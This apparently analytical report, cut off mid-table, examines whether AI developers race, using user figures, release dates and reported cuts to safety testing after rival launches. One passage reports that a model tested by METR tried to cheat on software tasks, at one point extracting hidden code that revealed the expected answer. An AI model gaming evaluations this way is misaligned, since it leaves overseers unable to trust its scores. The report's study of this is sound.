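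The market was growing quickly anyway. Based on Cohen and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT's users and market share, the whole market grew from about 137 million to about 500 million daily users, or roughly 4% a month. Growth around launches was well above that average. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that press coverage or the season might explain some of it, and that they counted the same growth more than once when launches came close together.

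A more basic problem is that a company can lose users to rivals even in a growing market. ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to about 79% over the period, even as its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. With its original share of the final market, it would have had about 50 million more daily users. But some of those people might never have tried an assistant without its rivals' apps and advertising, so 50 million is not an estimate of how many users it lost. Such an estimate would require knowing how fast ChatGPT would have grown without the rival launches.

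An episode in early 2026 is similarly ambiguous. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, millions of people moved toward Claude in a protest called QuitGPT. In Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), McCarthy, one of the researchers, noted that OpenAI's active users stayed about flat while Anthropic's rose sharply, and took this as further evidence that the market expands. But OpenAI had been adding millions of users a month, so staying flat was a loss. The episode also shows that users will switch in large numbers even when the technology hasn't changed.

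The study leaves out sales to businesses and software developers, which matter most for Anthropic. In December 2025, Claude's phone app had about 2.5 million daily users, who brought in 7.6 cents each per day. That comes to about $17 million a quarter, just over 1% of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2025. Evidence about phone users is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic and OpenAI take large customers from each other.

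Professional customers seem able to switch easily. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied records from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach hundreds of AI models through one connection. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of users bought from at least two providers. But people who want to switch are more likely to choose such a service, and it handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Second Thoughts reports that many specialists favoured Anthropic's coding tools in late 2025 and began returning to OpenAI's a few months later.

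Google has a different reason to fear a rival. According to Cohen and colleagues, it earns over $260 billion a year from advertising, and each question someone asks ChatGPT instead of Google is a lost chance to show an advertisement. Google's own assistant, Gemini, had over 60 million daily users on phones but earned only about $40 million a year from them at the December 2025 rate. Cohen and colleagues interpret Gemini as a way to keep people from leaving Google. If they are right, this is the best example here of investment that depends on a rival, because an owner of both Google and ChatGPT would have much less reason to stop people from switching. But they inferred the motive from the figures, and Google may also expect Gemini to make its other products more useful.

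### What share prices can show

Investors have a strong incentive to work out who gains and loses from a new model. Borri and colleagues ranked companies by how closely their share prices moved with growth in AI use. Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed shares in the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for other known influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9%, which is only weakly statistically significant. Releases by less advanced developers had smaller effects.

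This is evidence that investors learn something from major releases about which companies AI will help. It is not evidence about racing, because Borri and colleagues sorted companies by exposure to AI, and most of them buy AI or are affected by it rather than develop it. The 1.7% gap could mean either that the exposed companies rose or that the others fell.

A better test would track the share prices of a developer's direct competitors when it releases a surprisingly good model. Those prices should fall if launches mainly take customers from rivals, and rise if launches mainly show that the technology is better than people thought. Both effects may occur at once, in which case prices would show only the net effect. The test would also be hard to run on the two companies that matter most, OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares during the period that Borri and colleagues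 studied.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer has less reason to hurry if rivals will soon win back the customers its launch attracts. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that the United States and China are not in a race because neither could keep a lead for long. Its main reason is that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

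Competitors can also train their models on the answers of a leading company's models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson add that AI has few network effects. Such effects help the first company keep its customers, because its product becomes more useful as more people join.

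Some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on practical skills that are hard to write down, while ideas about AI spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs. The argument that technology spreads quickly is therefore stronger for training methods than for chips and data centres.

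The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, sees several forces that favour the leaders. He argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that the two companies earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid everyone for a scarce supply. Large training runs also favour companies that can spread the cost over many customers. If AI then speeds up its own development, the leaders get the fastest tools first. Arbel and Tokson reply to this last point that returns to research usually diminish, and that electricity and factories would still limit the leader. The strength of this effect remains unsettled, but a developer that gives it even a modest probability has a reason to care about being first.

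A short lead can still be worth competing for. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after someone first reaches it, by about 66% in a quarter. They suggest that developers may briefly be able to charge extra for being first. The fall works out to about 30% a month, so a developer that arrives a month late might have to charge nearly a third less for the same ability. Some of the fall comes from cheaper methods and chips, which also lower the late developer's costs. But if even a third of it came from competition, delay would be expensive, and a new contest would begin with every generation of models. Second Thoughts estimates that a product whose quality is about eight months behind is no longer competitive.

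Leaks also reduce the reward for research, because rivals get part of the benefit without paying for it. In the invented example above, the single owner was willing to spend when many ideas leaked because it kept the benefits. Leaks can therefore make competing developers invest too little in ideas while still hurrying to sell the models they have.

The most serious objection to using Arbel and Tokson's argument to doubt that developers race is that people act on what they believe. If two companies both think that the first to build a very powerful AI will win permanently, each will hurry, even if the winner's lead would have vanished in four months. Arbel and Tokson make this point themselves when they warn that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because one country's investment alarms the other into investing more, which then seems to confirm the original fear. Their evidence is therefore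 better support for the claim that racing would be a mistake than for the claim that nobody races.

Developers' secrecy partly shows what they believe about leads. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. A company that had no rivals, or that thought its lead worthless, would not have had this reason. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its profits, or it may have thought that faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous, and the redactions fit both motives.

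## Release dates and rivals' launches

AI companies keep much of their research secret, but their release dates are public. Commentators often cite these dates as evidence of a race, noting that developers release models more and more often and within days of one another. Both patterns are weak evidence, because better technology and chance can also produce them. A release date is much more informative when it can be compared with the date the developer had planned before a rival's surprise launch.

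### Are developers releasing models more often?

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the release dates of 67 flagship models that seven developers released between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases across all seven developers fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Segreto attributes much of this to more companies entering the market. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's gap fell from 116 days to 29 and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. These drops are about as steep as the whole group's, so new entrants can't explain most of the change since 2024.

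Whether a company has sped up depends on what counts as a release. Segreto includes only flagship models and counts models launched together as one release. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, lists 338 releases from January 2025 to October 2026, including small models and coding models. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor updates.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
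|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from January to October, 2025 and 2026 (Kadam) | 6, then 12 | 13, then 12 | 7, then 8 (Gemini only) |
| Average days between flagships, 2025 and 2026 (Segreto) | 55, then 29 | 52, then 35 | Longer in 2026 |
| Major releases a year, 2023 to mid-2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Roughly tripled, to 6 | More than doubled, to 5 | Flat until a rise to 4 in 2026 |

Kadam lists 21 models that OpenAI released in 2025, but Segreto's average gap between releases implies only about seven. OpenAI has sped up if only flagship models are counted, but not if small and specialised ones are included. The choice of months also matters, because the comparison in the table leaves out November and December, when eight of the 21 came out. Segreto and SwiftAlerts found no frontier model from Meta after April 2025, but Kadam lists one called Muse Spark in April 2026.

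Across the field, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, based on criteria such as record performance or frequent citation, and it keeps adding older ones, so the 2025 figure may rise.

According to Segreto, companies have also begun to ship smaller updates instead of saving everything for an annual flagship. A developer that splits one yearly release into four will look four times as fast without doing any more research. Epoch AI likewise warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster for purely mechanical reasons.

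A single release can have several dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four companies, found that the Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, although software developers in both places got access at the same time. In 2026 some models were released only to selected organisations. Anyone studying reactions to rivals should decide in advance which date to use, or they may choose whichever one falls closest to a rival's launch.

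Even a clear acceleration would not establish its cause. SwiftAlerts points out that it could come from AI tools that help build the next model, more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose five developers each release six models a year, on dates chosen at random. There are ten ways to choose two of the companies, and any two companies have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of releases between them. That makes 360 cross-company pairs a year. Two releases fall within one day of each other if the second comes on the same date as the first, the day before or the day after, which has a probability of 3/365. The expected number of near-coincidences is therefore:

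360 × 3/365 ≈ 2.96

The number of near-coincidences in a year roughly follows a Poisson distribution with this average, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of a year with none is e^(−2.96), or about 5%. About 95% of years will therefore have at least one, even if developers ignore each other.

Real launches coincide by chance more often than this, because companies mostly release models on working days. With 250 possible dates instead of 365, the expected number rises to 4.3 a year. Some developers also release more than six models a year. By Kadam's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini team made 12, 12 and 8 releases in the first ten months of 2026. That gives 336 pairs in 304 days, so these three alone would produce about 3.3 near-coincidences by chance. Chance is therefore enough to explain a pair like Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's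 GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 2 and 3 September 2026 according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026).

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research called them "dueling models" in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026). In the example with five developers, two companies would release on the same date about once a year. How often they would release within 15 minutes of each other depends on their release habits.

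| When companies launch | Launches within 15 minutes of each other |
|---|---|
| At any minute of the year | About once in 49 years |
| On working days, at any time within the same four hours | About once in 6 years |
| On working days, always at the same hour | More than once a year |

If the two companies don't usually make announcements at the same hour, chance is a poor explanation for the timing of the February launches, and one company probably timed its announcement to match or pre-empt the other's. That would be a response to a rival, but possibly a very small one, because moving an announcement by an hour doesn't reduce safety testing. Bringing a launch forward by several weeks to reach that date would matter far more, but we can't tell from the closeness of the two announcements whether either company did so. OpenAI also had its own reason to launch that week, since it advertised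 its Codex coding app during the Super Bowl three days later.

### Causes that move everyone at once

Launches may also cluster more than chance predicts because of common shocks. When a new generation of chips reaches several developers in the same few months, they can start larger training runs at about the same time and will tend to finish together. A company that holds a developer conference every spring will want to announce something there, whatever its rivals are doing.

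A shared method can also bring release dates close together. In Kadam's list, the next reasoning models after OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) are DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March). If each company needed a few months to apply the same idea, the models would have come out at about the same time even without pressure to match one another.

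Holidays produce some of the clearest clusters of releases. In February 2026, the month of the Lunar New Year, Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai and Meituan all released models in China. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) describe a new custom of timing releases to the holiday, which they trace to the success of DeepSeek's R1 just before the previous year's festival. If they are right, the holiday isn't a pure common shock, since companies may choose it partly because a competitor did well with a holiday release, or because they don't want to be the only one with nothing new.

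### Comparing real dates with shuffled ones

A researcher can account for chance and some common shocks by shuffling the release dates. The researcher first counts the near-coincidences in the real calendar, then uses a computer to generate thousands of shuffled calendars in which each developer makes the same number of releases on different dates. If the real calendar has more near-coincidences than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

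The result depends on how the computer shuffles the release dates. Suppose the real calendar has eight near-coincidences. If the computer scatters releases over the whole year, the imaginary calendars might average three near-coincidences, and only about 1% of them would have eight or more. But if it moves each release only within its own month, so that busy months stay busy, they might average six, and about 26% would have eight or more. Whatever made some months busy would then account for most of the apparent evidence of rivalry.

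Shuffling release dates within each month can also hide real reactions. If one launch provokes three others that month, the shuffled calendars will contain all four, so the month will look just as busy in them. Some companies may also avoid a rival's launch date to get more attention, which would offset some of the clustering caused by companies that time their launches to coincide.

Comparing rivals' releases in the week after a launch with those in the week before helps show whether rivals are reacting to it. A holiday or conference should bring extra releases in both weeks, while a reaction can only come afterwards. The comparison works best for unexpected launches, because a developer that hears about a rival's plans may try to release first.

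### Checking whether a planned date moved

Comparing planned and actual release dates can show how much a rival changed a developer's timetable. Suppose a developer plans on 1 March to release a model on 30 April. A rival unexpectedly launches a strong model on 10 March, and the developer then releases its own on 10 April. If nothing else changed, the rival's launch brought the release forward by 20 days.

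This design needs a surprise launch and a record, written before the launch, of what the company planned. Accounts given afterwards are a poor substitute, because people misremember their plans and a company may not want to look panicked.

One changed release date is not enough to show that a company is racing. The Verge (2025) reported that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, limited server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. A researcher would therefore have to compare how often companies bring releases forward after a rival does something unexpected with how often they do so in other weeks.

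Quick changes to release dates are especially useful evidence. A developer that releases a model two or three weeks after a rival's launch can't have used much of what the launch revealed about the technology, so the change is mostly a response to the rival's new position.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 is unusually well reported. Google had launched Gemini 3 on 18 November, with strong benchmark results, and immediately added it to its search engine. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Information broke the story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), drawing on its own sources, reported that Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025)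 reported that Altman had also promised in the memo a new reasoning model for the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

The Verge then reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, that GPT-5.2 would be the company's first response to Gemini 3 and would come out on 9 December. 9to5Mac, summarising that report, wrote that the code red would bring the upgrade sooner than expected. The Wall Street Journal also described OpenAI as racing to respond to Google, according to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. GPT-5.2 came out two days after the reported date and 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5.

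OpenAI rejected this account. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had been building the model for many months, and business customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, concluded that OpenAI must have finished the model before the code red. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that executives also said it was wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, because OpenAI was developing several releases at once.

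Both accounts can be true. Suppose OpenAI worked on GPT-5.2 for eight months and brought the release forward by ten days because of Gemini 3, shortening the work by about 4%. Simo would then be right that the model had long been in preparation, and The Verge's sources would be right that OpenAI was responding to Google.

Simo's evidence is also stronger against the idea that the code red changed the release date than against the idea that Gemini 3 did. Altman wrote the memo 13 days after Google's launch and already expected a release the following week. OpenAI could have changed the date because of Gemini 3 in late November, before the code red. If "several weeks" of customer testing means three, the testing began around 20 November, which was also after Google's launch.

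GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3, but that timing alone proves little. In the example with five developers, about 79% of releases would by chance come within 23 days after a rival's release. OpenAI's release schedule from before 18 November would be far more useful.

| Date for GPT-5.2 in the last schedule before Gemini 3 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About 11 December, unchanged for months | Gemini 3 did not move the date |
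| About 11 December, but January in an earlier version | OpenAI may have expected Gemini 3 and tried to keep up, or the work may have gone well |
| Late December or January | Gemini 3 probably brought the date forward, unless later versions give another reason |
| No date | The schedule can't settle the question |

There is better evidence that Gemini 3 changed what OpenAI worked on. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and some work on AI agents. In this case there is a record of the earlier plan, because the memo named projects that staff would otherwise have continued. Advertising and shopping were meant to bring in money, so OpenAI gave up some near-term revenue to protect ChatGPT. The episode also shows that a rival can slow some of a developer's work while speeding up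 the rest. According to Keegan's summary, Altman even told teams to pause work on artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, with another product update in late January. By then Altman had concluded that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than expected, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The reaction therefore reflected OpenAI's fears in early December more than the harm Google's launch did.

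### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 surprised far more people. Baciak and colleagues put the resulting fall in market value at $589 billion. The release makes a good natural experiment because few competitors can have planned for it.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would release o3-mini around the end of January, and it released the model at the end of that month. R1 therefore did not noticeably move the date. Without the earlier announcement, an observer could easily have counted o3-mini as a quick reaction to R1.

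A week after R1 came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch can change a developer's plans, or at least its stated intentions. But Altman did not say which releases, and the most obvious candidate, the full o3 model, came out later than planned. OpenAI had expected to release it shortly after o3-mini but did not do so until April. R1 did affect priorities inside the company, since Kahn and colleagues name DeepSeek among the threats that had led to earlier code reds.

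Alibaba also released Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, but the timing of that release is harder to interpret. ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent released models in the same month, and the Lunar New Year began on 29 January. A dated internal plan from Alibaba could show whether DeepSeek's R1 or the holiday determined the timing.

### Why a moved date does not show a loss of safety

If a schedule proved that OpenAI had brought GPT-5.2 forward by ten days because of Gemini 3, that would establish a response to a rival but not a loss of safety. OpenAI might have taken the ten days from tests for dangerous behaviour, or equally from polishing the model's answers, arranging servers or preparing the marketing.

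Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the release so that they had more time to improve the model (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). Their request is evidence that the early date meant forgoing some improvements, but it doesn't show whether those would have made the model safer or only better at tasks such as spreadsheets.

Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. A developer can shorten a protocol and still follow it, so this assurance isn't conclusive either. Comparing the safety tests OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 with the tests it completed before release would provide much better evidence.

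A developer under pressure from a rival can also cut safety work without changing its release date. Suppose testing uncovers a problem that would normally take two weeks to fix, but the developer releases on schedule because a rival has just launched. Comparing the planned and actual release dates would not reveal the two weeks of skipped safety work.

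## Safety testing cut when a rival launches

A developer in a race has a reason to shorten its safety testing as soon as a rival launches. Technical opportunity is a reason to build faster, but not to test less in those particular weeks. A cut in testing just after a rival's launch therefore helps distinguish the two explanations better than spending or release dates can.

Technical opportunity can still shorten testing over the years. If a finished model would earn $5 million a day instead of $1 million, each day of testing costs five times as much in lost sales, and even a developer without rivals might test for less time. But that cost rises gradually as the technology improves, and another company's launch doesn't suddenly raise it unless the launch shows that customers are keener than anyone thought. A developer that neglects danger to others would test too little all year, so that neglect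 can't easily explain a sudden cut either.

Four questions help show how strongly a reported cut in safety testing points to a race. Was the developer's own technology unchanged? Did its safety effort actually fall? Did a rival make its move before the cut? Is there another explanation? The answers for the best-known cases follow.

| Release | Own technology unchanged? | Safety effort fell? | Rival moved first? | Main alternative explanation |
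|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, March 2023 | Largely | Yes | Yes | The rival's launch also revealed demand |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | No | Probably, but with no clear baseline | Unclear | Managers fixed the date for other reasons |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | No | Testing time did | No single move | Automated tests and growing demand |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No | Reporting did, testing unknown | Unclear | The model was less capable than others |
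| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | No, but the change was modest | Yes, for one outside tester | Unclear | An update may need less testing |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, during testing | OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny |

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had chatbots years before ChatGPT but did not release them to the public. It announced one called Meena in 2020 and judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a republished New York Times article. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google executives told staff that the company had similar capabilities but faced a greater risk to its reputation. Yet Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, two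 months later. Its willingness to release a chatbot had changed much more than its technology, since, according to Fortune (2023), Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google already had.

The evidence that Google's standards fell is unusually specific. The company scores its products' readiness in areas such as child safety and fairness. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that at a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested that a fairness score of 80% or 85%, instead of 99%, might be enough for a launch. Child safety still needed 100%. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" that month and, according to employees, thought the public might forgive the faults of a product labelled an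 experiment.

In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the review told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that the edits corrected mistaken assumptions and listed additional risks. According to Gennai, a group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

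Other kinds of review also sped up. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish within a day, and that features that once took a quarter to prepare took a week. Faster review is weaker evidence than the lower fairness score, because Google may only have removed delays that did nothing for safety. Some employees also believed Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots.

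The best alternative explanation is that Google learned from ChatGPT's popularity that people wanted chatbots and would forgive errors. Google could reasonably conclude this because ChatGPT attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users despite its mistakes. A company without rivals might have relaxed its standards after learning the same thing from a survey, so any change made for that reason isn't an effect of rivalry. But that company would have had little reason to hurry, because nobody could have taken its search users while it finished its reviews. Google's case is good evidence that rivalry had some effect, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in standards rivalry caused.

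In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft moved most members of an ethics team to other groups. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since that summer. In mid-March 2023 the company laid off the rest of the ethics team, which had been working on its Bing chatbot. The layoffs look like a result of competition with Google, but the order of events matters because the team's decline began before ChatGPT's release.

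Microsoft may still have been racing. One of its executives, Sam Schillace, wrote to colleagues that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". A developer that expects a race can cut safety work before any rival launches a product, so a test based on timing will not detect those cuts.

### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI created the Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing whether its models could help cause a catastrophe. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply it. A Washington Post investigation, republished in the Sun Journal, found that staff had squeezed the tests into a single week, despite complaints, to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

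An OpenAI representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". Before the final model was ready, the team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with senior managers that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback would have protected both the launch date and the public, provided that a week was long enough to notice a problem.

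The episode is good evidence that OpenAI fitted its testing around the launch date, but weaker evidence that a rival caused this, because the staff who complained blamed a date set by OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention a competitor. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it may have wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements. It may also have wanted the revenue, or have set the date before it knew how long the new testing procedure would take. A memo explaining why OpenAI's leaders chose that week in May would be more useful than more accounts of how stressful the testing was.

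OpenAI had never put a major model through the full procedure, so nobody can say how long the tests would normally have taken. The company promised to allow more time in future, which suggests that its own staff thought a week was too short.

### From months to days in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers of the o3 model had only days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. A test lasting a few days would miss such abilities unless the methods had become much faster.

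The newspaper's sources disagreed about the reason for the shorter tests. Some said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But according to Windows Central, one person testing o3 attributed the rush to growing demand, which a company with no rivals would also want to satisfy. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) presented the shorter tests as evidence of a race, although the figures alone are consistent with both explanations.

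The two figures come from models released about two years apart. In between, OpenAI gained stronger competitors, but it also gained better technology, more customers and automated tests. If OpenAI's testing had already fallen to about a week for GPT-4o in May 2024, then competitors' launches in early 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, can't have caused most of the decline. This assumes that the six months for GPT-4 and the week for GPT-4o cover the same kinds of test, which they may not.

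The Decoder also describes a test that OpenAI appears to have dropped for its newer models, which automation explains less easily. OpenAI had said it would sometimes give a model extra training on dangerous tasks, to see what a determined criminal could get it to do. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. Omitting a test is a clearer loss of safety effort than running it faster, but there is no sign that OpenAI omitted this one because of a particular launch.

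OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. According to AllSides (2025), OpenAI told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model". *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI later argued that the model introduced no new modalities, such as sound or video, and no new ways for people to interact with it. At first only software developers could use GPT-4.1, but OpenAI added it to ChatGPT within about a month.

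OpenAI may have run safety tests on GPT-4.1 even though it released the model without a safety report. GPT-4.1 came out a few weeks after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the timing is weak evidence of a reaction to Google, because most models come out within a few weeks of some rival's. In the week of the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI also added a clause about rivals' conduct to its safety framework, which Goldman and Kahn (2025) covered in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The clause makes a link between competition and safety at OpenAI more plausible, but it doesn't explain the missing report.

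### Two releases from 2026

Outside testers now provide a better record of testing times than newspapers can. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5, starting on Thursday 13 November 2025, and six of those were working days. It had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, so its testing time roughly halved in about ten weeks. A US government centre had a one-week window for both models.

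Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need significant time to develop the experiments, and Anthropic launched the model without one.

This is the best documented cut of 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of Opus 4.6. The tests were already over by then, so that launch can't have shortened them unless Anthropic knew about it beforehand. As with GPT-5.2, a dated internal schedule could settle the matter. Anthropic might have planned three days for the British institute all along, on the reasonable view that an update to a recently tested model needed less work. Apollo's response is some evidence against that view, since Apollo thought it needed experiments that did not yet exist.

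OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a possible counter-example. SecureBio tests models for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates each step of the testing. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

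The testing also changed the model. SecureBio tested an early version with its external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. If OpenAI had abandoned outside tests in response to Anthropic's launch, it could have released the model before SecureBio's final report arrived.

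One completed test is only modest evidence that the rival's launch did not influence OpenAI. OpenAI may have planned to release the model even later, or it may have cut other tests. It also had special reasons to be careful that autumn, because it had just cancelled another model's October launch after failed safety tests (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*) and California's attorney general was investigating it. A developer under less scrutiny might have responded differently to the same rival launch.

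### Checking the innocent explanations

OpenAI attributes its shorter testing partly to automation. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well have shortened testing, since a computer can ask a model thousands of dangerous questions overnight. To check, a researcher could run the automated tests on GPT-4 and see whether they find in a few days what human testers took two months to discover. The researcher could also compare testing times across products, because automation should shorten testing permanently for every product to which it applies, whether or not a rival has just launched something.

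Automation may also save less time than it appears to. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so a quick run of the tests would not have been enough to interpret the result.

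It is also reasonable to spend less time testing an update if it really is small. Version numbers are a poor guide to size, because companies choose them partly for marketing. A researcher could instead plot testing time against the gain in capability over the previous model, using many releases. If small gains go with short tests whether or not a rival has just launched, the short tests probably reflect the size of the updates. If equally large gains get less testing after a rival's launch, competition is probably the reason. Developers could also define a frontier model in advance, which would make claims like OpenAI's, that GPT-4.1 was not one, easier to judge.

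A late safety report is the easiest of the three to check. OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about three months after the model's launch, but staff had done the catastrophic-risk tests before the launch. OpenAI also reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks. Test logs carry dates, and outside testers know when they started and finished, so a researcher needn't rely on the publication date to work out when the testing happened.

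An accurate record of the days spent on testing may not show that the testing was incomplete. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A better measure is the share of planned tests that the developer finished on the version it released.

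Developers' reports are an uneven source for such a measure because each company decides which details of its tests to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) therefore compares the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. Outside evaluators are not fully independent either. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

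### Comparing exposed and unexposed products

A researcher could compare products that a rival's launch threatens with products that it doesn't, instead of judging each cut separately. Suppose a competitor launches an excellent coding model. The launch threatens other developers' coding models but mostly not their speech-transcription models. The following numbers are invented.

| Average days of safety testing | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
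|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed products | 30 | 18 | −12 |
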